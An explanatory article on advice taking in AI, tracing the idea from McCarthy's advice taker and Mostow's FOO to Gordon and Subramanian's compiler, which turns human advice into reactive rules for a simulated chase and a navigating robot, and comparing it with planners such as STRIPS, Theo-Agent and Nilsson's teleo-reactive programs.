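# Compiling human advice into reactive rules before an agent acts

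## What it means for an agent to take advice

Advice taking is a line of artificial intelligence research that aims to build programs people can direct by telling them, in general terms, what to achieve. One way to do this is to translate the advice, before the program has to act, into simple rules that link sensor readings to actions. Researchers tried this in the early 1990s on simulated vehicles and a mobile robot. The method bears on how much people can know beforehand about what any machine will do when they instruct it.

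A person might tell a robot to reach a target at the other end of a room and avoid the boxes scattered over the floor. The robot can measure the range (distance) and bearing (direction from the robot) of the target and of an obstacle, and it can turn or change its speed. Diana Gordon and Devika Subramanian gave a simulated agent almost exactly this task and equipment, plus a clock, in a 1993 paper for *Multistrategy Learning*, a special issue of the Slovenian computing journal *Informatica*.

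The robot cannot carry out the instruction as it stands, because avoiding is not one of its actions. It can turn left or right, but the advice mentions neither, and the better choice depends on where the box is. The robot also cannot tell directly whether it is avoiding something. Gordon and Subramanian define an agent as avoiding an object if the object is not close and the agent is not moving head-on towards it. A range reading shows whether the object is close, once somebody has decided which distances count as close. Determining whether the agent is moving head-on requires its heading, the direction in which it moves relative to the object, and the navigating agent had no sensor for heading.

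Advice such as "avoid" can be turned into an action using knowledge so ordinary that nobody giving the advice would think to mention it. For example, if a box is on my right and I turn left, I am no longer heading for it. Gordon and Subramanian's compiler used such facts to work back from "avoid" to a turn.

### The terms, on the robot's example

*Advice* is a recommendation from a person to achieve a goal under stated conditions. For the robot it might run: when an obstacle is close, avoid it; when none is close, get near the target. Gordon and Subramanian write the general form as

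set of states → achieve(goal)

and they do not require that the agent can perceive the states on the left. It may have to act first to find out whether the advice applies. The definition is narrower than everyday usage, which would also count a hint about what to pay attention to as advice.

An *embedded agent* is a program or robot that senses and acts in an environment that keeps changing while it decides. For example, a robot moving toward a stationary box gets closer to it while computing.

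A condition is *operational* if the agent can sense it directly, and an action is operational if the agent can perform it directly. "The box is to the right" and "turn left" are operational for this robot, but "avoid the box" is not. Whether advice is operational depends on the agent as well as the advice. If the robot had a heading sensor, the head-on condition would be operational as currently worded.

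*Operationalization* is the translation of advice into operational conditions and actions. In the systems most relevant here, it produces *reactive rules*, which specify an action for given sensor readings, with no further planning. An example is "If a box is close and to the right, turn left." Let P be the set of possible sensor readings and A the set of actions. A full description of an agent would map histories of readings, P*, to A. Gordon and Subramanian use the usual simplification, P → A, in which the action depends only on the current readings. Two situations with the same current readings therefore trigger the same rules, even if the situations differ.

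The rule "always turn left" is executable, but it would send the robot round in circles. Gordon and Subramanian therefore require that translated rules, besides being executable, test for the conditions under which the person wanted the goal. The actions that follow must also bring the agent into a state where the goal holds.

### From McCarthy's proposal to the game of Hearts

The idea of a program that takes advice is nearly as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), presented at a conference in 1958, proposed a program called the advice taker. A person would improve its behaviour by making statements to it, and would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked or what it already knew.

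McCarthy's motive was to make machines that learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but McCarthy saw no way for a machine to discover an abstract principle of the game. Trying random changes to low-level code would not work, because a small change in strategy may need a large and intricate change in the code. He concluded that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told, and his design required interesting changes in behaviour to be simple to express.

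McCarthy then compared instructing a machine with commands and instructing it with statements about the situation and the goal. A procedure written as commands runs faster because someone has already laid out the steps, and it doesn't require the machine to have prior knowledge. Statements let the machine use knowledge it already has. Their order matters less, so afterthoughts are easy to add, and the instructor needs to know less about the machine's current state. Compiling advice is an attempt to combine these advantages. The person supplies goals and facts, and the agent ends up running something close to a list of commands.

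McCarthy's worked example was a trip to the airport. The program's premises are that the speaker is at his desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that the speaker wants to be at the airport. It deduces that walking to the car and then driving would get him there, and deducing the sentence "do: go from desk to car, walking" triggers the action. The reasoning starts from the speaker's current location, which a separate routine would supply at the time. McCarthy admitted that he had no complete answer to how the program would select the relevant premises from everything in its memory, or how the deduction should proceed from them.

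In the discussion at Teddington, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas, but he also made a narrower objection that still holds. McCarthy had treated "at" as transitive, so that if the desk is at home and home is at the county, the desk is at the county. Bar-Hillel replied that if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the same reasoning puts everything next to everything else. The word "avoid" carries the same risk. The meaning of a piece of advice depends on background definitions that the adviser may never see, and if a definition is faulty, good advice leads to faulty conclusions.

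The programming language LISP came out of the effort to build a system for experiments with the proposed advice taker, as McCarthy explained in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I*. According to lecture notes from Cardiff University, there were very few attempts to build advice-taking systems before the late 1970s.

Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, named the translation step "operationalizing" and defined it as turning expressions that are well defined but not effective into ones that a machine can execute. Their test case was Hearts, a card game in which each player puts down one card per round, or trick, the winner of the trick takes all the cards, and certain cards carry penalty points. One piece of advice for the game is not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver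 for Making Advice Operational*, used this advice to show where the difficulty lies. The advice is clear, but a player cannot apply it directly without seeing the opponents' cards.

Mostow's program FOO (for First Operational Operationalizer) worked on such advice by rewriting it. Cardiff University's *Example Learning System* sets out the steps for "avoid taking points":

- A person writes the advice as a LISP expression.
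- FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" by their definitions. The goal becomes: while each player plays a card and the winner takes the trick, let it not happen that I take points.
- It splits the trick into its stages. Playing a card gives nobody points, so only the moment when the winner takes the cards matters.
- It matches "I take a point card" against "the winner takes the cards played". The two coincide when I am the winner and the trick contains points, so the goal reduces to not winning a trick that has points.
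- That is still not usable, since a player does not know who will win. After some further steps FOO arrives at a condition on the player's own card: when following the suit led in a trick that may contain points, play low.

The final rule is executable but weaker than the advice, because playing a low card makes winning the trick less likely without ruling it out. Mostow allowed for this by describing the result of operationalization as a procedure that may be only heuristic. The advice also does not determine a single procedure. His later program BAR could turn the same advice into very different procedures by applying different sequences of transformations, and a user still had to choose among the alternative plans.

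A further difficulty is how to combine several pieces of advice. In *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues tried to play Hearts using the eleven pieces of advice that Mostow had made operational. They knew of no program that had done so before. The pieces often recommended different cards, sometimes recommended every legal card, and nothing indicated which should prevail. In three tournaments of 100,000 games, where a low score is good, a random player averaged between 6.90 and 7.22 points a game. A player that counted each piece as a vote averaged between 4.17 and 4.36, and players that also learned how much weight each piece deserved in a given situation averaged between 3.45 and 3.86. Translation alone had therefore made the advice useful, but it had left open how to combine the pieces. The robot has the same problem on a small scale, because Gordon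 and Subramanian's navigation advice also told it to keep its speed high, whether or not there was an obstacle in front of it.

### When the person speaks, when the program translates, when the agent acts

A person gives advice, then a program translates it, and then the agent applies it. These steps can happen immediately after one another or days apart.

They are close together in *Brainstormer*, a system Jones (1990) built to plan responses to terrorist crises. The planner works on a problem until it gets stuck, then records what information is missing. The user offers advice only after this, in the form of a proverb. Given "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful", the program translated the proverb into the planner's vocabulary, used it to explain the attack by living conditions in refugee camps, and suggested building public housing there. The whole process,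 from proverb to suggested plan, is part of solving one existing problem.

Jones pointed out that FOO, by contrast, had no current problem when the advice arrived and built a complete problem solver from the advice itself. Jones described research of this kind as treating the advice taker as a compiler for a very high-level language. McCarthy's airport traveller falls between FOO and Brainstormer, because most of the statements are in memory long beforehand but the program reasons from them only when the wish to travel comes up.

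*Precompilation* means translating advice well before the agent applies it. Gordon and Subramanian translate advice as soon as they have it, and for many possible states at once, because the agent is not yet in any of them. They had in mind tasks in which carrying out a plan is urgent but working it out is not. A designer can let a compiler run all afternoon before the agent acts. Planners that start from the agent's current state have to do the same work during the task, when a robot approaching a box has perhaps a second to respond.

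Jones's account of advice also gives the best reason to doubt that early translation is wise. People never communicate everything relevant; they leave out what the listener can work out from the situation, and a good advice taker has to fill it in. A program that translates advice before the situation arises has less information for filling it in. If someone says "avoid obstacles" on Monday for a run on Friday, the Monday translation cannot reflect that Friday's obstacle is a curtain the robot could push through. Yet Jones also observed that an adviser cannot be on hand the instant a need arises. His remedy was to store the unmet need until advice came, which suits a planner that can stop and wait, but a moving robot usually cannot.

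### Three things a designer might want

Gordon and Subramanian translated advice early for speed. Early translation also lets people inspect the finished rules before the agent acts, which may give them more control over it. This *controllability* has three parts here.

The first is prediction, meaning whether the designer can say which way the robot will turn given certain readings. The second is checking before use. With the robot still switched off, the designer might search for a rule that steers it towards a nearby box, or for readings that no rule covers. The last is intended change. If the designer changes the advice to keep the robot twice as far from the boxes, the robot should keep that distance, still reach the target, and otherwise behave as before. McCarthy's hope for the advice taker was mainly about intended change.

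Control theory uses "controllable" in a different sense, for a system that suitable inputs can drive from any state to any other in finite time. This property is separate from predictability. A robot that can spin on the spot but not roll forward is not controllable, because no input will get it across the room, though its designer may predict its every movement. A robot with excellent motors and steering can be controllable even if nobody can foresee what its program will do next.

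Improving one of the three parts may not improve the others. A planner that reasons as it acts can follow changed advice at its next decision, but it produces no list of rules to inspect beforehand. A compiled rule set can be inspected, but it must be recompiled whenever the advice changes, and changing just the definition of "avoid" may change many rules at once. The compiler must also cover situations that the agent may never meet, and it may still miss the one that the agent does meet. Which of the three parts does early translation improve, and what does it make worse?

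## How the compiler turns a goal into rules

Gordon and Subramanian explain how the compiler turns advice into rules in their Informatica paper, using a chase as an example.

Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, had modelled the chase as a plane evading a missile. The missile starts faster than the plane but cannot turn as tightly. It loses speed as it manoeuvres and falls if it becomes too slow. In Gordon and Subramanian's version, an agent has to escape a pursuer for a limited time. Both lose speed when they turn, but only the pursuer's loss is permanent. The agent can sense the time, its own last turning rate, and the pursuer's speed, range, bearing and heading. It controls only its own turning rate.

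The expert advice for this chase was to slow the pursuer while it is fast and avoid it once it is slow. An agent that can only turn cannot directly carry out either part.

### What goes in and what comes out

Gordon and Subramanian supply the compiler with the advice and several kinds of background knowledge. In the table below, S stands for a set of states, A for the set of actions, and A_M for the movement actions. The examples come from the chase.

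| Input | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | S → achieve(goal) | If the pursuer is slow, avoid it |
| Facts | S | The pursuer is chasing the agent, and both are moving |
| Definitions of terms | S → S | X avoids Y if Y is not close to X and X is not moving head-on towards Y |
| Rules about how the world changes | S × A → S | If the pursuer turns hard, it slows down |
| Rules about what other agents do | S × A → A | If Y is chasing X and is close to it, Y copies X's turn |
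| Spatial knowledge base | S × A_M → S | If Y is to the right of X and X turns left, X is not moving head-on towards Y |
| Operational sensors and actions | a list | The pursuer's speed, range and bearing; the agent's turning rate |

Advice and background rules both have the form "if this, then that". Advice is a recommendation, such as "If the pursuer is slow, avoid it", while a background rule is a claim about the world that can be false, such as "If the pursuer turns hard, it slows down". The compiler uses the background rules to work out how the agent can follow the advice.

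The spatial knowledge base contains ten rules, which are specific versions of two everyday observations. If something is on one side of me and I turn to the other side, I am no longer facing it. If I move towards something, it gets closer. The rules are qualitative and use left, right and close instead of angles or distances. Gordon and Subramanian separated them from the other rules so that designers would not have to rewrite them for each new task. The same ten rules served for the chase, the navigation task and the real robot. This is good evidence that they are reusable, but only within a narrow family of tasks, because all three involve a single agent steering across a flat surface.

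The definitions and the rules about the world and other agents are specific to the task, and a person has to write them. The chase had three: the definition of "avoid", the rule that a hard turn slows the pursuer, and the rule that a close pursuer copies the agent's turn. The navigation task needed only the definition of "avoid", which Gordon and Subramanian had intended only for the chase but found they could reuse.

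The compiler outputs a mapping from sets of sensor readings to actions, written 2^P → A. P is the set of individual readings, such as "range is close" or "bearing is left", 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, and A is the set of actions. The mapping uses subsets because the agent has several readings at any moment, and a rule can test some of them and ignore the rest. The mapping may recommend more than one action for the same readings, in which case the program that runs the rules has to choose.

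### Two stacks and four cases

The compiler works backwards from the goal, a method programmers call backward chaining. It looks for a rule whose conclusion is the goal, treats that rule's conditions as new goals, and repeats the process until only sensor readings and an action remain.

Two stacks keep track of the work. A stack is a pile from which a program always takes the item on top. The goal stack holds what the compiler still has to deal with. The condition stack holds the sensor readings that the finished rule will test, and it starts out empty. The compiler first puts the goal of the advice on the goal stack and then puts the conditions of the advice on top of it. From then on it repeatedly takes the top item off the goal stack and does one of four things:

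1. If the item is a condition that the agent can sense, the compiler moves it to the condition stack.
2. If the item matches a fact, the compiler drops it, since there is nothing left to test.
3. If the item is not operational, the compiler finds every background rule whose conclusion matches it. For each of these rules, it puts the rule's conditions and any action on the goal stack and carries on from there.
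4. If the item is an action that the agent can perform, the compiler forms a reactive rule. Everything on the condition stack becomes the "if" part and the action becomes the "then" part. The compiler then clears the condition stack.

If the goal stack runs out before the compiler reaches an action, it clears the condition stack and forms no rule.

The compiler also marks the background rule it has just used so that it will not use it again. Without the mark, it could apply the same rule endlessly. For example, the rule that a close pursuer copies the agent's turn explains one vehicle's turn by another's, so the compiler could then try to explain the second turn with the same rule.

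Because the compiler tries every matching rule, the same advice can lead to several reactive rules. Gheorghe Tecuci, who edited the Informatica issue, described this as operationalizing the advice in all possible ways. Gordon and Subramanian's compiler keeps all the alternatives it finds, so any choice between them can be made only once the agent is running, whereas Mostow's BAR left the choice to a user.

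### From "don't face it" to a turn

Gordon and Subramanian illustrate the procedure with a simplified piece of advice: if the pursuer is slow, achieve not moving head-on towards it. The agent can sense the pursuer's speed. Its heading sensor, as Grefenstette and colleagues define it, measures which way the missile is moving relative to the plane. But the goal concerns the agent's own direction of movement, so the compiler has to find a rule for that goal.

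One rule in the spatial knowledge base has a conclusion that matches the goal: if the pursuer is on the right and the agent turns left, the agent is not moving head-on towards the pursuer. The stacks then change as follows.

| What the compiler has just done | Goal stack, top item first | Condition stack |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded the advice | pursuer is slow; agent is not head-on | empty |
| Moved the speed reading across (case 1) | agent is not head-on | pursuer is slow |
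| Replaced the goal using the movement rule (case 3) | pursuer is on the right; turn left | pursuer is slow |
| Moved the bearing across (case 1) | turn left | pursuer is slow; pursuer is on the right |
| Reached an action and formed a rule (case 4) | empty | empty |

The finished rule is: if the pursuer is slow and on the right, turn left.

The spatial knowledge base also contains the mirror image of the movement rule, in which the pursuer is on the left and the agent turns right. The compiler goes back to the point where it replaced the goal, uses the mirrored rule instead, and forms another reactive rule: if the pursuer is slow and on the left, turn right.

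The printed procedure has a gap here. After forming the turn-left rule, the compiler clears the condition stack, which removes "pursuer is slow". If the compiler continued with the empty stack, it would produce "if the pursuer is on the left, turn right", regardless of the pursuer's speed. The agent would then have a rule for turning away from a fast pursuer on its left, although the advice is to slow a fast pursuer down. It would have no corresponding rule for a fast pursuer on its right.

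Gordon and Subramanian's published turn-right rule includes the speed condition, and in their diagram both branches start from a condition stack that already contains it. The procedure therefore works as they intended only if each branch has its own copy of the two stacks. Copies also keep conditions from a failed branch out of the next one, since the printed procedure clears nothing when a branch reaches an item that no rule matches. A programmer who followed the printed text with shared stacks would get a different agent from the same advice.

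The order in which the compiler puts items on the goal stack also matters. The real advice for a slow pursuer was to avoid it, and the definition of "avoid" has one part about distance and one about direction. If the compiler takes the distance part first, "not close" becomes a test, because the agent can sense range, and the result is "if the pursuer is slow, not close and on the right, turn left". That rule does not apply when a slow pursuer is close, which is when the agent has most reason to turn. If the compiler takes the direction part first, it reaches "turn left" and forms its rule while the distance part is still on the goal stack. The published rules have no range test, which fits this second order, but Gordon and Subramanian do not specify an order for the parts of a definition.

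### Slowing down a fast pursuer

The advice for a fast pursuer shows the compiler combining rules about different things. The agent cannot slow the pursuer directly, and no single rule connects the agent's actions with the pursuer's speed. With the inputs that Gordon and Subramanian list, the derivation goes like this:

- The compiler takes "the pursuer is fast" off the goal stack. The agent can sense this, so it goes on the condition stack.
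- The next item is "the pursuer slows down". The agent has no sensor for that, but there is a rule that a hard turn slows the pursuer, so the new item is "the pursuer turns hard".
- The agent can neither sense nor control the pursuer's turning rate. The rule about copying applies here, with "hard" filled in for the kind of turn. It leaves three items: the pursuer is chasing the agent, the pursuer is close, and the agent turns hard.
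- "The pursuer is chasing the agent" is one of the facts, so the compiler drops it.
- "The pursuer is close" is a sensor reading, so it goes on the condition stack.
- "The agent turns hard" is an action that the agent can perform.

The resulting rule is to turn hard if the pursuer is fast and close. The agent lets the pursuer come near and then turns sharply, which makes the pursuer turn sharply too and permanently lose speed. The compiler derived this tactic from a goal and two claims about the pursuer, neither of which describes a tactic on its own.

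The advice for the chase produced sixteen rules in all. Gordon and Subramanian print five of them in qualitative form:

| Pursuer's speed | Range | Side | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | close | either | turn hard |
| fast | not close | left | turn left |
| fast | not close | right | turn right |
| slow | any | right | turn left |
| slow | any | left | turn right |

If the pursuer is fast but still some way off, the agent turns towards it, because the tactic for slowing it down works only at close range.

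The two rules for approaching a fast pursuer cannot have come from the procedure as printed. To derive them, the compiler has to treat "the pursuer is close" as something to bring about, then apply the movement rule that turning towards something brings it close. But the agent can sense range, so case 1 immediately turns "close" into a test, and the compiler never looks for a way to make it true. Gordon and Subramanian mention in a footnote that a few of their rules came from a variant of the algorithm, which they left out for clarity and described in an unpublished manuscript. They do not say which rules, but the two approach rules are likely candidates.

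The navigation task has the same problem. One piece of advice told the agent to get close to the target when no obstacle is close. The agent can sense its range to the target, so the printed procedure would move "the target is close" to the condition stack, find nothing left on the goal stack, and finish without producing a rule. A working compiler has to track whether each item is a condition to check or a goal to achieve, and the published version does not.

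Mixing up the two can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose somebody adds the advice "if the pursuer is slowing down, avoid it". The agent can sense the pursuer's speed, but no single reading shows whether the speed is falling, so "slowing down" is not operational. Gordon and Subramanian explain that the compiler handles such a condition as it does a goal, by looking for rules that conclude it. It would find the rule about hard turns, then the rule about copying, and produce "if the pursuer is close, turn hard". The adviser wanted the agent to wait and see whether the pursuer slowed down, but the compiled rule makes the agent slow the pursuer down. This did not happen in the experiments, because the agent could sense every condition in the advice for both tasks.

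### From words to numbers

The agent's sensors deliver numbers, so Gordon and Subramanian's last step is to replace each qualitative word in the rules with a default range of values. If speed has two values, slow and fast, they cut the range of possible speeds in half. A bearing of "left" becomes [6..12], where the numbers are positions on a clock face. Under the rule for a fast, close pursuer, the agent turns hard left if the pursuer's speed is between 700 and 1000 and its range is between 0 and 750. The word "left" in the action is new. The deduction produced only "turn hard" and gives no reason to prefer one side, since a close pursuer copies a turn in either direction.

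Deducing rules in words rather than numbers greatly reduces the number of cases. Grefenstette and colleagues report over 25 million combinations of sensor values in the chase, with nine possible turns for each. The five printed rules distinguish only two speeds, two distances and two sides, and together they cover all eight resulting cases. They do not test the time, the agent's last turn or the pursuer's heading. The rules may still miss some sensor values, depending on where someone sets the numerical boundaries for each word.

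The 1990 paper gives the scales needed to judge these defaults, assuming the later simulator kept them. Range runs from 0 to 1500, so "close" is exactly the lower half. Speed runs from 0 to 1000, so "fast" is the top 30 per cent rather than the upper half. Gordon and Subramanian do not print the range of speeds that counts as "slow". If it goes up to 700, every speed has a rule, but if it stops at 500, a pursuer travelling at 600 is neither slow nor fast, and none of the five rules fully matches. The scales may also have changed slightly, because the 1990 range sensor moved in steps of 100, and 750, the upper limit of "close", is not one of those steps.

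A small difference at a boundary can reverse what the agent does. Suppose every speed below 700 counts as slow, and the pursuer is on the left at a range of 1000. At a speed of 700, the agent turns left, towards the pursuer. At 650, one step lower on the 1990 speed sensor, it turns right, away from the pursuer. The adviser asked for this change of tactic but didn't specify the speed at which it should happen.

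The clock positions raise a different problem. On the 1990 scale, 12 o'clock is directly ahead of the agent and 6 o'clock is directly behind it, so "left", defined as [6..12], includes both. The paper doesn't give the range for "right". If it mirrors "left" and runs from 12 round to 6, a slow pursuer straight ahead is on both the left and the right, and the agent has one rule for turning right and another for turning left. If "right" covers only 1 to 5 o'clock, the rules don't conflict, and the agent always turns right when a slow pursuer is straight ahead. Either range may be acceptable, but the spatial knowledge base can't be used to choose between them, because its rules contain the words "left" and "right" but no clock positions.

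Gordon and Subramanian treat these ranges as a first guess. They describe the compiled rules as a parametric design, a plan whose structure is fixed but whose numbers are still open. To improve the numbers, they use a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects variants of a rule set. Their early studies suggested that changing these ranges affected performance less than changing some other settings. The ranges still seem to need care, however. In the navigation task, one careful choice of range reduced the number of compiled rules from 42 to 9. On the Nomad 200 robot, where the conditions are numeric ranges such as 17 to 85 for a particular sonar sensor, they had to adjust the ranges somewhat by hand.

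### What the deduction depends on

The compiler can only combine what people have given it. Suppose the designer forgets the rule that a close pursuer copies the agent's turn. The compiler still gets from "slow the pursuer down" to "the pursuer turns hard", but it finds no sensor, fact or rule for that item, so it stops and produces nothing for a fast pursuer. The printed procedure does not report the failure. The designer gets sensible rules for a slow pursuer and has to notice that the rules for a fast one are missing.

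Leaving out a movement rule has a similar effect, sometimes on only one side. Without the movement rule for something on the right, the compiler would still produce a rule telling the agent to turn right when a slow pursuer is on the left, but no such rule for a slow pursuer on the right. Gordon and Subramanian expect some gaps in the compiled rules, and they add to every set one rule that recommends a random action under any conditions. The agent then has something to do when no other rule applies, but that action isn't based on the advice.

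They also expected gaps in the spatial knowledge base. It was complete enough for deduction alone to produce good starting rules in their two simulated tasks, but they thought further tasks would require more powerful methods. They were considering an approach like that of DISCIPLE, Tecuci's learning system, which can prompt a user for the knowledge it lacks.

A false background rule is harder to notice than a missing one, because the output looks complete. If somebody types "right" instead of "left" in a movement rule, the compiler will produce "if the pursuer is slow and on the right, turn right". The derivation is valid, but the agent steers towards the pursuer it is supposed to avoid. None of the four cases includes a check of background rules against the world.

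A rule can be inaccurate even without a typing error. In English, the movement rule is that something gets closer if I move towards it. The formal version is that something *is close* if it is on the left and I turn left while moving. One turn will not usually make a distant object close. The error does little harm in the chase, because the agent reapplies its rules at every step and the pursuer is approaching anyway. It would matter more if the other object were moving away faster than the agent could follow, since the compiler would still treat the turn as a way of getting close.

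The rule about copying is also a simplification. The missile that Grefenstette and colleagues describe steers towards the plane's predicted position and cannot turn as tightly as the plane, so it does not copy a hard turn exactly. The tactic only requires that a hard turn by the agent makes the pursuer turn hard enough to lose speed, which is plausible at close range. If the pursuer instead flew straight on and came back later, the agent would gain nothing by turning hard.

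A rule that is nearly always true can fail when its words are converted to numbers. An agent that turns away from something on one side normally doesn't end up facing it. But a pursuer directly behind the agent, at 6 o'clock, counts as "left", and the compiled rule is to turn right. Grefenstette and colleagues allow turns of up to 180 degrees. If "turn right" were given that value, the agent would turn to face the pursuer.

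The compiler also creates a risk by removing facts from the finished rules. The hard-turn tactic depends on the pursuer chasing the agent, but the compiler dropped this condition because it was listed as a fact, so the rule tests only speed and range. If the pursuer gives up the chase and later passes close by at high speed, the rule will still recommend a hard turn.

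## Preparing for possible states or planning from the current one

A planner that reasoned during the chase could take into account that the pursuer had given up, unlike the compiled rule. How much this advantage matters depends on how long the reasoning takes and what changes in the meantime.

### A box in the way

Suppose the robot is driving towards its target when somebody puts a box close in front of it, slightly to the right.

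One way to respond comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. In this classical style of planning, as Kaelbling (1988) explains in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, a designer describes each action by its preconditions and effects. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. For the box, the descriptions might be:

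| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the box on the left | A box ahead; room on the left | The path to the target is clear | A box ahead |
| Pass the box on the right | A box ahead; room on the right | The path to the target is clear | A box ahead |
| Drive to the target | The path to the target is clear | The robot is at the target | |

If there is room only on the left, the search produces a plan to pass the box on the left and then drive to the target. The planner needs a description of the current state, including the space on either side of the box, so it cannot begin until the box is there. It also needs a description of each action's effects. Kaelbling thought complete knowledge of these effects was unrealistic in most real settings, partly because a robot's actions are often as small as setting the speed of one wheel.

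Gordon and Subramanian's compiler turns advice into rules before the robot encounters an obstacle. While driving, the robot only has to read the obstacle's range and bearing and apply the matching rule, such as "if an obstacle is close and on the right, turn left". However, this rule doesn't check for room on the left. If there is a wall there, the rule would turn the robot towards it, while the planner, working from the current state, would send the robot around the other side.

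Suppose the box slides to the left while the robot is responding. The planner's description of the world is then out of date, and its plan may lead into the box. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe the usual remedy, which is to monitor each action and return control to the planner if the action doesn't have the intended effect.

A robot using STRIPS could also recover from some changes without replanning. Nilsson (1994) recalls in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* that the system could store a plan as a "triangle table", which paired each step with the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still work. The program that executed the plan chose the latest step whose conditions held. If somebody took the box away, the robot could skip to "drive to the target". If the box moved to the left and blocked the planned route, no stored step would fit and the robot would have to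 plan again. If the box keeps moving, a planner that starts again whenever its assumptions fail may never finish.

The compiled rules have no stored route that could go out of date. Once the sensors detect the box on the left, the mirror-image rule applies and the robot turns right. But the navigation agent has no sensor for an obstacle's movement. If a person carries the box across the room from left to right, the robot turns in the direction the person is walking while the box is still on its left. A planner with a good model of people walking might have waited.

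Georgeff and Lansky observed that an agent often learns how best to reach a goal only while carrying out its plan. Their example was a trip from home to the airport. Compiled rules can use this information only if it comes as a sensor reading that some rule tests.

### Planning the first time only

Tom Mitchell's Theo-Agent began by planning its actions and relied more on reactive rules as it gained experience. *Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) describes using it to control a Hero 2000 mobile robot that searched a laboratory for garbage cans. The agent repeatedly sensed its surroundings, chose an action and started it. When it had no stored choice that was still valid and no matching rule, it made a plan, took the first step, and created a rule so that it would not have to plan again in similar situations.

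One of the robot's goals was to approach objects between 25 and 100 inches away. On its first cycle, it had no rules and measured a distance of 41.5 inches. The planner calculated that moving forward 10 inches twice would reduce the distance to 21.5 inches, which satisfied the goal. The robot moved forward once. On the next cycle, a new rule recommended the second move without planning.

The agent made its rules by explanation-based learning, in which a program works out why an action was right and keeps only the conditions used in that explanation. One plan was to face a nearby object and then measure it to find out whether it was a garbage can. Under the resulting rule, the robot would face the object if, among other conditions, it had not identified the object, the object was 15 to 25 inches away and off to one side, and the battery reading was above 70. The rule included neither the plan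 nor the goal, so a person reading it would have to work out from the sensor ranges what the robot was trying to do.

Mitchell reported these times from a typical run:

| How the agent chose its action | Time to decide | Time for the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Made a simple plan | 34.3 seconds | 36.8 seconds |
| Made a very similar plan, reusing stored results | 5.5 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Applied learned rules | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

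The improvement is large, but the agent gets it only after it has met a similar situation. The robot also had the goal of backing away from objects 3 to 15 inches away. Suppose that the first time this goal matters, an object is 10 inches away and approaching at a third of an inch per second. If planning takes as long as in the first row, the object would reach the robot before the robot had decided to move. Precompilation avoids this delay.

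Mitchell presented the times as an existence proof for a real robot with fairly simple goals. The robot typically learned between five and fifteen rules, and testing *r* rules one after another took about 80 + 14*r* milliseconds. By that formula, testing ten rules takes 0.22 seconds and testing a thousand takes about 14 seconds. An agent with many rules would therefore need a faster way to find the matching one, whether it learned the rules or a compiler produced them.

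Mitchell's method learns rules only for situations the robot actually meets, instead of compiling everything at design time. This learning can also run alongside other methods that improve the agent's model of its actions. But the learned rules are only as good as the planner and model behind them, and they retain anything unnecessary in the planner's reasoning. For example, if the planner checks that a cup is not glued to the floor before the robot picks it up, the learned rule includes that check too.

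### Instructions about this situation and about imagined ones

Most earlier work on advising embedded agents gave them low-level information about which action to take. In their Informatica paper, Gordon and Subramanian name David Chapman as an exception because he gave his agent high-level advice. Chapman's program Sonja, described in his 1990 report *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, played a video game and could use a person's instructions during play.

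*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) contrasts two views of plans. In the first, an agent executes a plan as a computer executes a program. In the second, the agent has to interpret the plan, as it would instructions in ordinary language. If somebody says "go round it" as a box appears, the agent can work out from the scene which object "it" is and which side has room. A compiler processing the same advice before the box appeared would have no object to match to "it".

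Sonja still relied on a good deal of early compilation. Nilsson notes that Chapman compiled the rules for playing the game into digital circuitry before the program ran. Only the instruction had to be handled when the situation arose.

Scott Huffman and John Laird's Instructo-Soar, described in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), could use instructions about the current situation or a hypothetical one. If an instructor says, "If a box is close on your right, turn left," when there is no box in the room, the agent can set up that situation internally, simulate the turn, and try to explain how it helps achieve the goal. If the explanation succeeds, the agent learns a general rule.

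This is a form of precompilation, but the instructor chooses the situations one at a time. Gordon and Subramanian's compiler finds them itself by working backwards from the goal, so it will find the mirror-image case, which an instructor may forget, if the necessary movement rule is present. However, Instructo-Soar had ways of responding when it could not complete an explanation, including asking for more instruction, whereas the advice compiler as printed produces no rule.

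### Building the circuit during the run

Nilsson wanted robots to respond continuously to their surroundings, as a thermostat does, while keeping useful features of ordinary programs. His teleo-reactive programs are ordered lists of conditions, each paired with an action. The agent always performs the action for the first true condition, switching as soon as a different condition becomes the first true one.

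His program "amble" takes a robot to a location, *loc*, past any obstacles:

| Condition, checked from the top | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is at *loc* | Do nothing |
| The direct path to *loc* is clear | Go straight to *loc* |
| Always true | Amble to a new point to one side of the obstacle |

The last action calls the same program with a different destination. If the box moves, that destination moves with it. If the path becomes clear, the second condition becomes true and the robot abandons the detour. The robot therefore goes around the box, as in the STRIPS plan, but without a fixed route.

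Much of the computation happens in the function that calculates the new point. Nilsson assumes that the robot's perception provides this function and can also detect whether a path is clear. He recommends the method only where these calculations are fast compared with events in the world. Gordon and Subramanian's navigation agent had neither ability, so it would have needed better perception before it could use this program.

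Nilsson also states when such a program is sure to work. Write the list as K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, and so on down to Kₘ → aₘ, where K₁ is the goal. Each condition Kᵢ below the first must be one from which the action aᵢ normally brings about some condition higher in the list. At least one condition must also be true in every situation:

K₁ ∨ K₂ ∨ … ∨ Kₘ

If a program has both properties and there are no errors in sensing or execution, the agent will reach its goal. The last condition in "amble" is always true, so the program has an action for every situation. Whether each detour brings the robot closer to a clear path depends on how well the function chooses the new point.

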